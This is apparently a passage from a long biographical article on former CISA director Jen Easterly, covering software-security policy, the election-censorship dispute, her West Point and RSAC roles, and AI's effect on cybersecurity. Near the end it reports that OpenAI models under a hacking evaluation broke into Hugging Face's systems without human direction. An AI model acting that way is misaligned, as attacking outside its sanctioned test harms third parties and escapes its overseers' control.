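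Representative Troy Carter raised the best objection at the hearing, which was about cost. He asked what microeconomic model the government had for shifting the burden to software makers, and Easterly said she could not speak to that. She said she would rather pay more at the start for a safe product than suffer a ransomware attack later. Carter agreed in principle but pointed out that an extra charge could be a "deal-breaker" for people on low incomes. Her argument rests on incentives, so the lack of a cost estimate weakened it. Still, fixing a flaw once plausibly costs less than having thousands of customers deal with it separately.

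CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published guidance for manufacturers in April 2023. They asked companies to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and make security a concern of senior executives. In May 2024, at the RSA Conference, Easterly announced a pledge with more specific goals. Sixty-eight companies signed at first, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Ivanti, and more than 250 had done so by the time she left. They promised to show measurable progress within a year on:

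- wider use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security updates
- a public policy that lets researchers report flaws without fear of a lawsuit
- complete and timely public records of flaws
- better means for customers to find evidence of an intrusion

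Some companies reported results. Amazon Web Services said that more than 750,000 of its customers' most powerful accounts had turned on multifactor authentication between April and October 2024, but it had begun requiring this for some accounts anyway. Companies also chose their own measures, so their results are hard to compare. CISA does not appear to have published a company-by-company assessment.

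Critics said a voluntary pledge could not compel companies to act, and Easterly largely agreed. She did not want CISA to become a regulator, because she thought companies would stop confiding in an agency that could punish them. She wanted Congress to compel them instead. In a February 2023 speech at Carnegie Mellon University, she called for a law that would stop software makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts and protect those that followed good practices. Congress did not pass one. Without such a law, the pledge was a reasonable way to get willing companies to move faster, but it left the incentives she had complained about mostly unchanged.

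### Warnings about AI

Easterly applied the same reasoning to AI. At the April 2023 hearing she named China and AI as the two "epoch-defining" challenges. Representative Carlos Gimenez said the United States could not slow down AI because its adversaries would not. Easterly replied that she was not a technical expert on AI but feared governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to make cyber weapons and biological weapons. She argued that governments had built nuclear weapons and had reasons not to use them, whereas companies were building AI to maximize profits. She called for controls and guardrails but not a halt, and said society had already made the mistake of leaving security until later with the internet, software and social media.

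CISA published an AI roadmap in November 2023. The agency planned to use AI in its own work, help secure AI systems, protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, work with partners and hire people who understood the technology. Later that month, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued joint guidelines for developing AI securely, which agencies from 16 other countries endorsed. The guidelines covered design, development, deployment and operation. They advised developers, for instance, to consider how an attacker might corrupt training data or steal a model, and to protect against both.

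The guidelines were sensible but much narrower than her warnings. They were voluntary and dealt mainly with protecting AI systems from attackers. They did little about companies that secured their models well but sold them to customers who misused them, or about the profit motive that worried her. CISA had little power to do more. In her last week in office, the JCDC published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems.

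### What became of the programs

Easterly left on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. The new administration promptly dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. In April, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led CISA's secure by design work, resigned just before the pledge's one-year period ended for the first companies to sign it.

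That month CISA was planning to remove about 1,300 people, according to Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had quit or lost their jobs by August 2026. The agency had added about that many in Easterly's first two years. Those who left included David Stern, the driving force behind the ransomware warnings. Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to find out how the cuts had affected CISA's work.

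The administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress agreed to cut about $300 million, according to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin later put the cut at $385 million. She may have been using the proposed 2027 budget, which would leave CISA with $386 million less than it had in 2025.

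In August 2026 CISA also dropped six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. James Lewis, a longtime cyber policy expert, told McKay that many local water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. By 2023 CISA had nearly doubled its field staff over several years, partly to reach utilities like these, which have the fewest alternatives.

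CISA has since tried to rebuild its workforce. In September, about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They would replace roughly a quarter of the people who left, but they would not bring the same experience.

As of early December 2026, the Senate has not confirmed a successor to Easterly. Sean Plankey, Trump's first nominee, withdrew in April after his nomination stalled, and Nick Andersen has been acting director since February, according to ABC News' *Trump’s CISA pick rejects Jan. 6 as an 'attack'* (2026). In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that at his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised to study the gaps in the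 agency but would not say that it needed more money. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on the nomination.

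## The dispute over CISA's election work, the withdrawn West Point post and RSAC, 2023–2026

Much of the political anger at CISA during Easterly's term was about its work during the 2020 election, before she arrived, when Krebs was director and Trump was president. State and local officials sent CISA social media posts they thought were false, such as posts giving the wrong voting date, and CISA forwarded them to Twitter, Facebook and other platforms. Staff called this switchboarding. CISA typically told the companies that it would not reward or punish them for what they did with a report, and the companies decided for themselves whether to remove anything.

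### The censorship charge

There were good reasons to object to switchboarding. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and a company may find it hard to ignore a message from such a powerful department, even if the message includes a disclaimer. Some of the posts also came from Americans, and the First Amendment protects much false speech about politics.

Easterly inherited a team that worked on misinformation, and at first she wanted to expand that work. In November 2021 she said that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure". She also set up an outside advisory committee with a subgroup on false information, led by Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher who studies online rumors. Twitter's top lawyer, Vijaya Gadde, was a member. But CISA dropped switchboarding in 2022, before that year's midterm elections. It kept a web page, started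 under Krebs, that answered common rumors about voting.

On 26 June 2023 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *The Weaponization of CISA*, a report accusing the agency of colluding with technology companies and researchers to censor Americans, and then of trying to cover it up. Their evidence included an email in which Suzanne Spaulding, a member of Starbird's group, wrote that it was "only a matter of time before someone realizes we exist". The email suggests that the group expected trouble, but people can fear publicity about lawful work, and it doesn't show that anyone in the group had censored anybody.

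Brandon Wales, by then CISA's executive director, called the charge "patently false" and said the agency had never censored speech or helped others to do so. He said it dealt with election disinformation by giving the public accurate information, in response to concerns from officials of all parties. Starbird published a long rebuttal in August. She said the committee's staff had quoted emails and notes out of context, and that her group had no part in running CISA's operations. She was defending herself as well as the agency, but she was right that an advisory committee can only give advice.

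The censorship charge fits 2020 much better than Easterly's tenure. She can fairly be criticized for describing Americans' thinking as a kind of infrastructure for a security agency to look after, which was bound to alarm people. But the practice that came closest to censorship ended while she was in charge.

The dispute also reached the Supreme Court. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued the Biden administration, and in October 2023 a federal appeals court held that CISA, among other agencies, had probably violated the First Amendment. On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They needed to show that a particular agency had probably caused a platform to restrict their posts and was likely to do so again. The platforms had their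 own reasons for removing posts, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports. The Court did not decide whether CISA's conduct in 2020 was lawful.

Before the 2024 election, Easterly repeatedly told the public that the voting system had never been more secure. She said hackers could not change the outcome, because voting machines are mostly offline, nearly all votes leave a paper record and thousands of local offices run the election separately. In October, CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence blamed Russians for a fake video of someone tearing up Trump ballots in Pennsylvania. A public statement like this is easier to defend than a private message to a platform, since anyone can read and dispute it.

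After the vote, Easterly said CISA had no evidence that malicious activity had materially affected election infrastructure. Krebs had lost his job after giving similar assurances in 2020. This time Trump won, so his supporters had little reason to dispute the count.

Republicans repeated the older complaint at Sean Plankey's confirmation hearing in July 2025. Senator Josh Hawley urged Plankey to get CISA "out of the speech-regulation business", as Sabin (2025) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Senator Bernie Moreno told Plankey that he was already much better qualified than his predecessor because he was "not completely insane".

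### The West Point chair

Five days after that hearing, on 29 July, West Point announced that Easterly would hold the Robert F. McDermott Distinguished Chair in the social sciences department, where she had once taught. The academy created the chair in 1943 and usually gives it to a prominent academic or official for a set term, according to CyberScoop's *Army Secretary forces West Point to rescind appointment given to Easterly* (2025). Douglas Lute, a former ambassador to NATO, had previously held it.

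Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked the appointment on X within hours. On Wednesday, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll ordered West Point to cancel it. *Army rescinds Biden cyber official's job offer after Laura Loomer pressure* (Axios, 2025) dates the announcement of the appointment to Wednesday, but CyberScoop, CNN's Bertrand and the Associated Press report in News4JAX's *Army secretary directs West Point to rescind appointment of Biden-era cybersecurity director* (2025) date it to Tuesday.

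Loomer complained of "Biden holdovers" at the Defense Department and tried to connect Easterly to the Disinformation Governance Board, which Homeland Security announced in 2022 with Nina Jankowicz as its director and abandoned within months. Loomer said Easterly had "brought in" Jankowicz, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army secretary orders West Point to terminate job offer*. But CISA did not run the board, as Axios pointed out, and Jankowicz said she had never worked with Easterly. Both women did work under Biden at Homeland Security, a department with more than 200,000 employees.

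Driscoll posted his memo on X. It ended West Point's "gratuitous service agreement" with Easterly, according to an AFP report in Space War (2025). In government usage, "gratuitous" service is unpaid, so the Army was probably not going to pay her a salary, though the Washington Examiner took the word as Driscoll's opinion of the agreement. Driscoll also ordered a review of the academy's hiring and told it to stop letting outside groups choose its staff.

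The memo gave no clear reason for removing Easterly in particular. An Army spokesperson told CyberScoop that the service wanted to prepare future officers for "the demands of the modern battlefield". This is a strange reason to turn away one of the four officers who planned US Cyber Command. Driscoll may have had real concerns about outside groups, but he acted a day after Loomer's post, and it is hard to believe he would have done so without it.

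The administration may have had its own grievance against Easterly. Cybersecurity Dive reported that she became a target after she spoke at the RSA Conference in spring 2025 and criticized Trump's demands for loyalty. That April, Trump had revoked Krebs's security clearance and accused him of abusing his authority at CISA.

Easterly replied on LinkedIn on Thursday. She called the episode a casualty of "casually manufactured outrage" and said she would keep mentoring and leading, "not with bitterness, but with grace". The next week she told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that losing the post was disappointing. By then she had joined the advisory board of Huntress, which sells security services mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. She said she liked its work with organizations that attackers target but that cannot afford much protection, a concern she also had at CISA.

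### RSAC and the government's withdrawal

RSAC named Easterly its chief executive on 15 January 2026. According to RSAC, the job covers the San Francisco conference, events abroad, a start-up contest, education programs and a new membership service for security professionals. Hugh Thompson, who has long chaired the conference's program committee, stayed on as executive chairman.

The same day, Nextgov's *Trump officials consider skipping premier cyber conference* (2026) reported that White House and CISA officials were discussing whether to stay away because of Easterly. Eight days later, speakers from CISA, the FBI and the NSA were no longer listed on the conference's March schedule. CISA said it regularly reviewed its engagements "to ensure maximum impact and good stewardship of taxpayer dollars". It did not answer when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had made this decision only after her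 appointment. The FBI and the NSA declined to comment.

The administration has never confirmed that Easterly was the reason. The NSA and Cyber Command had already canceled their public appearances at the 2025 conference, according to Axios' *Trump administration turns out in SF* (2025). But CISA and FBI officials spoke that year and had planned to speak again in 2026. Saving money alone doesn't explain why three agencies changed their plans in the same week.

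Easterly answered in WIRED's *Former CISA Director Jen Easterly Will Lead RSAC Conference* (2026) that she is "not a political person" and is "a lifelong independent". Her career partly supports this, since she worked in the White House for both Bush and Obama. But she had also served in Biden's administration and criticized Trump in public, which seems to have been enough for this White House. She has been careful since then, and in March she told The Register's *Jen Easterly, cybersecurity's 'relentless optimist'* (2026) that she would welcome the government back "with open arms".

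The conference ran from 23 to 26 March. Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) put attendance at more than 43,500, about the same as in 2025, with slightly fewer exhibitors, so the withdrawal evidently did not keep customers away. Some regulars noticed a change in mood. Joshua Corman, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Where do we go from here* (2026), agreed with another attendee that the conference "felt subdued", but he attributed this to uncertainty about what would come next in security and did not mention the missing officials.

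The government probably lost more than RSAC did. Former officials told Cybersecurity Dive that they had used the conference to find flaws in their plans. Jeff Greene, who worked on cyber policy at the White House and CISA, said some of his private meetings there on new regulations were "brutal" and had improved the policy. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide, said his office learned there that an international export-control agreement might restrict security software, and lawmakers then pressed the White House to renegotiate it. The White House published a short cyber strategy a few weeks before the 2026 conference, but nobody from the administration was there to explain it. Most of these critics had served under Democrats or had reasons to like the conference, but their examples are specific and believable.

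### AI and the end of cybersecurity

Easterly now argues that AI could remove much of the need for the cybersecurity industry, which exhibits at RSAC's events. In *The end of cybersecurity*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, she started from the argument about software makers' incentives that she had made at CISA, and added that the United States has no enforceable minimum standard for software security. Much of the code that runs critical infrastructure is also decades old, and rewriting it has cost too much to be worthwhile.

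AI could change these costs. It can help programmers write new code with fewer flaws, search existing code for flaws and suggest repairs, and refactor old code, which means rewriting it without changing what it does. If all this becomes cheap, attackers lose their easiest way in. Easterly pointed out that even Volt Typhoon's hackers had relied on ordinary defects.

In November 2025 Easterly told a futures industry conference that AI was both the most powerful defensive tool available and the fastest-moving threat, according to FIA's *Easterly* (2025). In March 2026 she told The Register that criminals were using it to write more convincing fraudulent emails, though she had not yet seen it create any new kind of risk.

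Her warnings became more urgent that spring, after Anthropic and OpenAI built models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. The companies first gave them only to selected technology firms, security companies and infrastructure operators. On 21 May, Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer (2026), two former government colleagues, interviewed her for *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*, an episode of their podcast. She called the models a "step change", though she had not used them herself and relied on people who had. She praised the companies for giving defenders a head start, but expected adversaries to have similar tools within a year. She predicted that cyber risk would fall greatly within two to three years, with "some significant disruption" before then.

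She hopes that by then ransomware will be a "shocking anomaly" instead of a "multi-trillion dollar business". That number is far too high for ransom payments. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, counted less than $1 billion of them in 2024. Estimates in the trillions usually cover the damage from all cybercrime.

The forecast's main weakness is that finding a flaw is only the start of the work, as Easterly herself said in the podcast. Someone has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get customers to install it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called this the expensive part and said nobody had funded it for the volume of reports now arriving. SANS, a security training organization, noted that submissions to HackerOne, which collects reports of flaws, rose 76% in March while the share that were genuine stayed at 25%.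 The number of real flaws to fix and the number of false alarms to read therefore both rose 76%.

By Easterly's own account, companies neglect security because they gain nothing from it, so they may neglect cheap repairs too. For this reason she still wants a law on software liability, and she also wants large customers to demand safer products. She cited JPMorgan, whose security chief published an open letter to its suppliers in 2025. Unlike a bank of that size, a small hospital mostly has to accept what it is offered.

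Other security leaders are more worried about the next few years. During the week of Easterly's first conference, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organizations were not ready. Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that they expected attackers to benefit over those years. Easterly's forecast is similar in that she also expects disruption first, but she is more confident about what follows. A water utility that cannot replace its equipment may face that disruption for much longer than two or three years.

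One precedent helps her case. Between 1999 and 2004, computer worms such as Code Red and SQL Slammer caused more than $250 billion in losses in today's money, by an estimate cited in a Lawfare article. The article's author, who had led a bank's response to the worms, wrote that the bank's good defenses made no difference because the worms exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft began a major effort to improve its security in 2002, and such worms later became much rarer. So fixing software at the source can work, but Microsoft acted only after its customers had suffered heavy damage.

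In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own models, which it had been evaluating on a test of hacking ability, according to the Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* (2026). Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reported that Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, called it the most consequential hack since the Morris Worm of 1988, an early program that spread itself across the internet.

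Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cleaned it up largely with its own AI, which supports Easterly's view that the technology helps defenders. But she wants AI to make such cleanups unnecessary. The incident also exposed a gap in her case for limited releases. One of the models involved was still unreleased, so restricting who could use it did not protect Hugging Face.

Restrictions may not last long. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026) that leading laboratories can filter dangerous requests, but nobody can add filters to copies of open models that people have already downloaded. He said open models were only a few months behind the leading laboratories' models, which fits Easterly's estimate that adversaries would catch up within a year. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the Hugging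 Face break-in.

### Current posts

Easterly still appears to lead RSAC. A 2026 security conference in Melbourne listed her as RSAC's chief executive, and there is no sign that she has left since. On 1 December, RSAC opened entries for the start-up contests at its 2027 conference (*RSA Conference 2027 Opens Annual Innovation Sandbox and Launch Pad Contest Submissions*, 2026). It has not said whether federal officials will attend the conference.

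Easterly also holds a visiting fellowship for practitioners at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, in its program on cyber and technology policy. She is also connected with Forcepoint, a data security company, but the biography on its website describes her only as the former director of CISA and gives no title for her role there.
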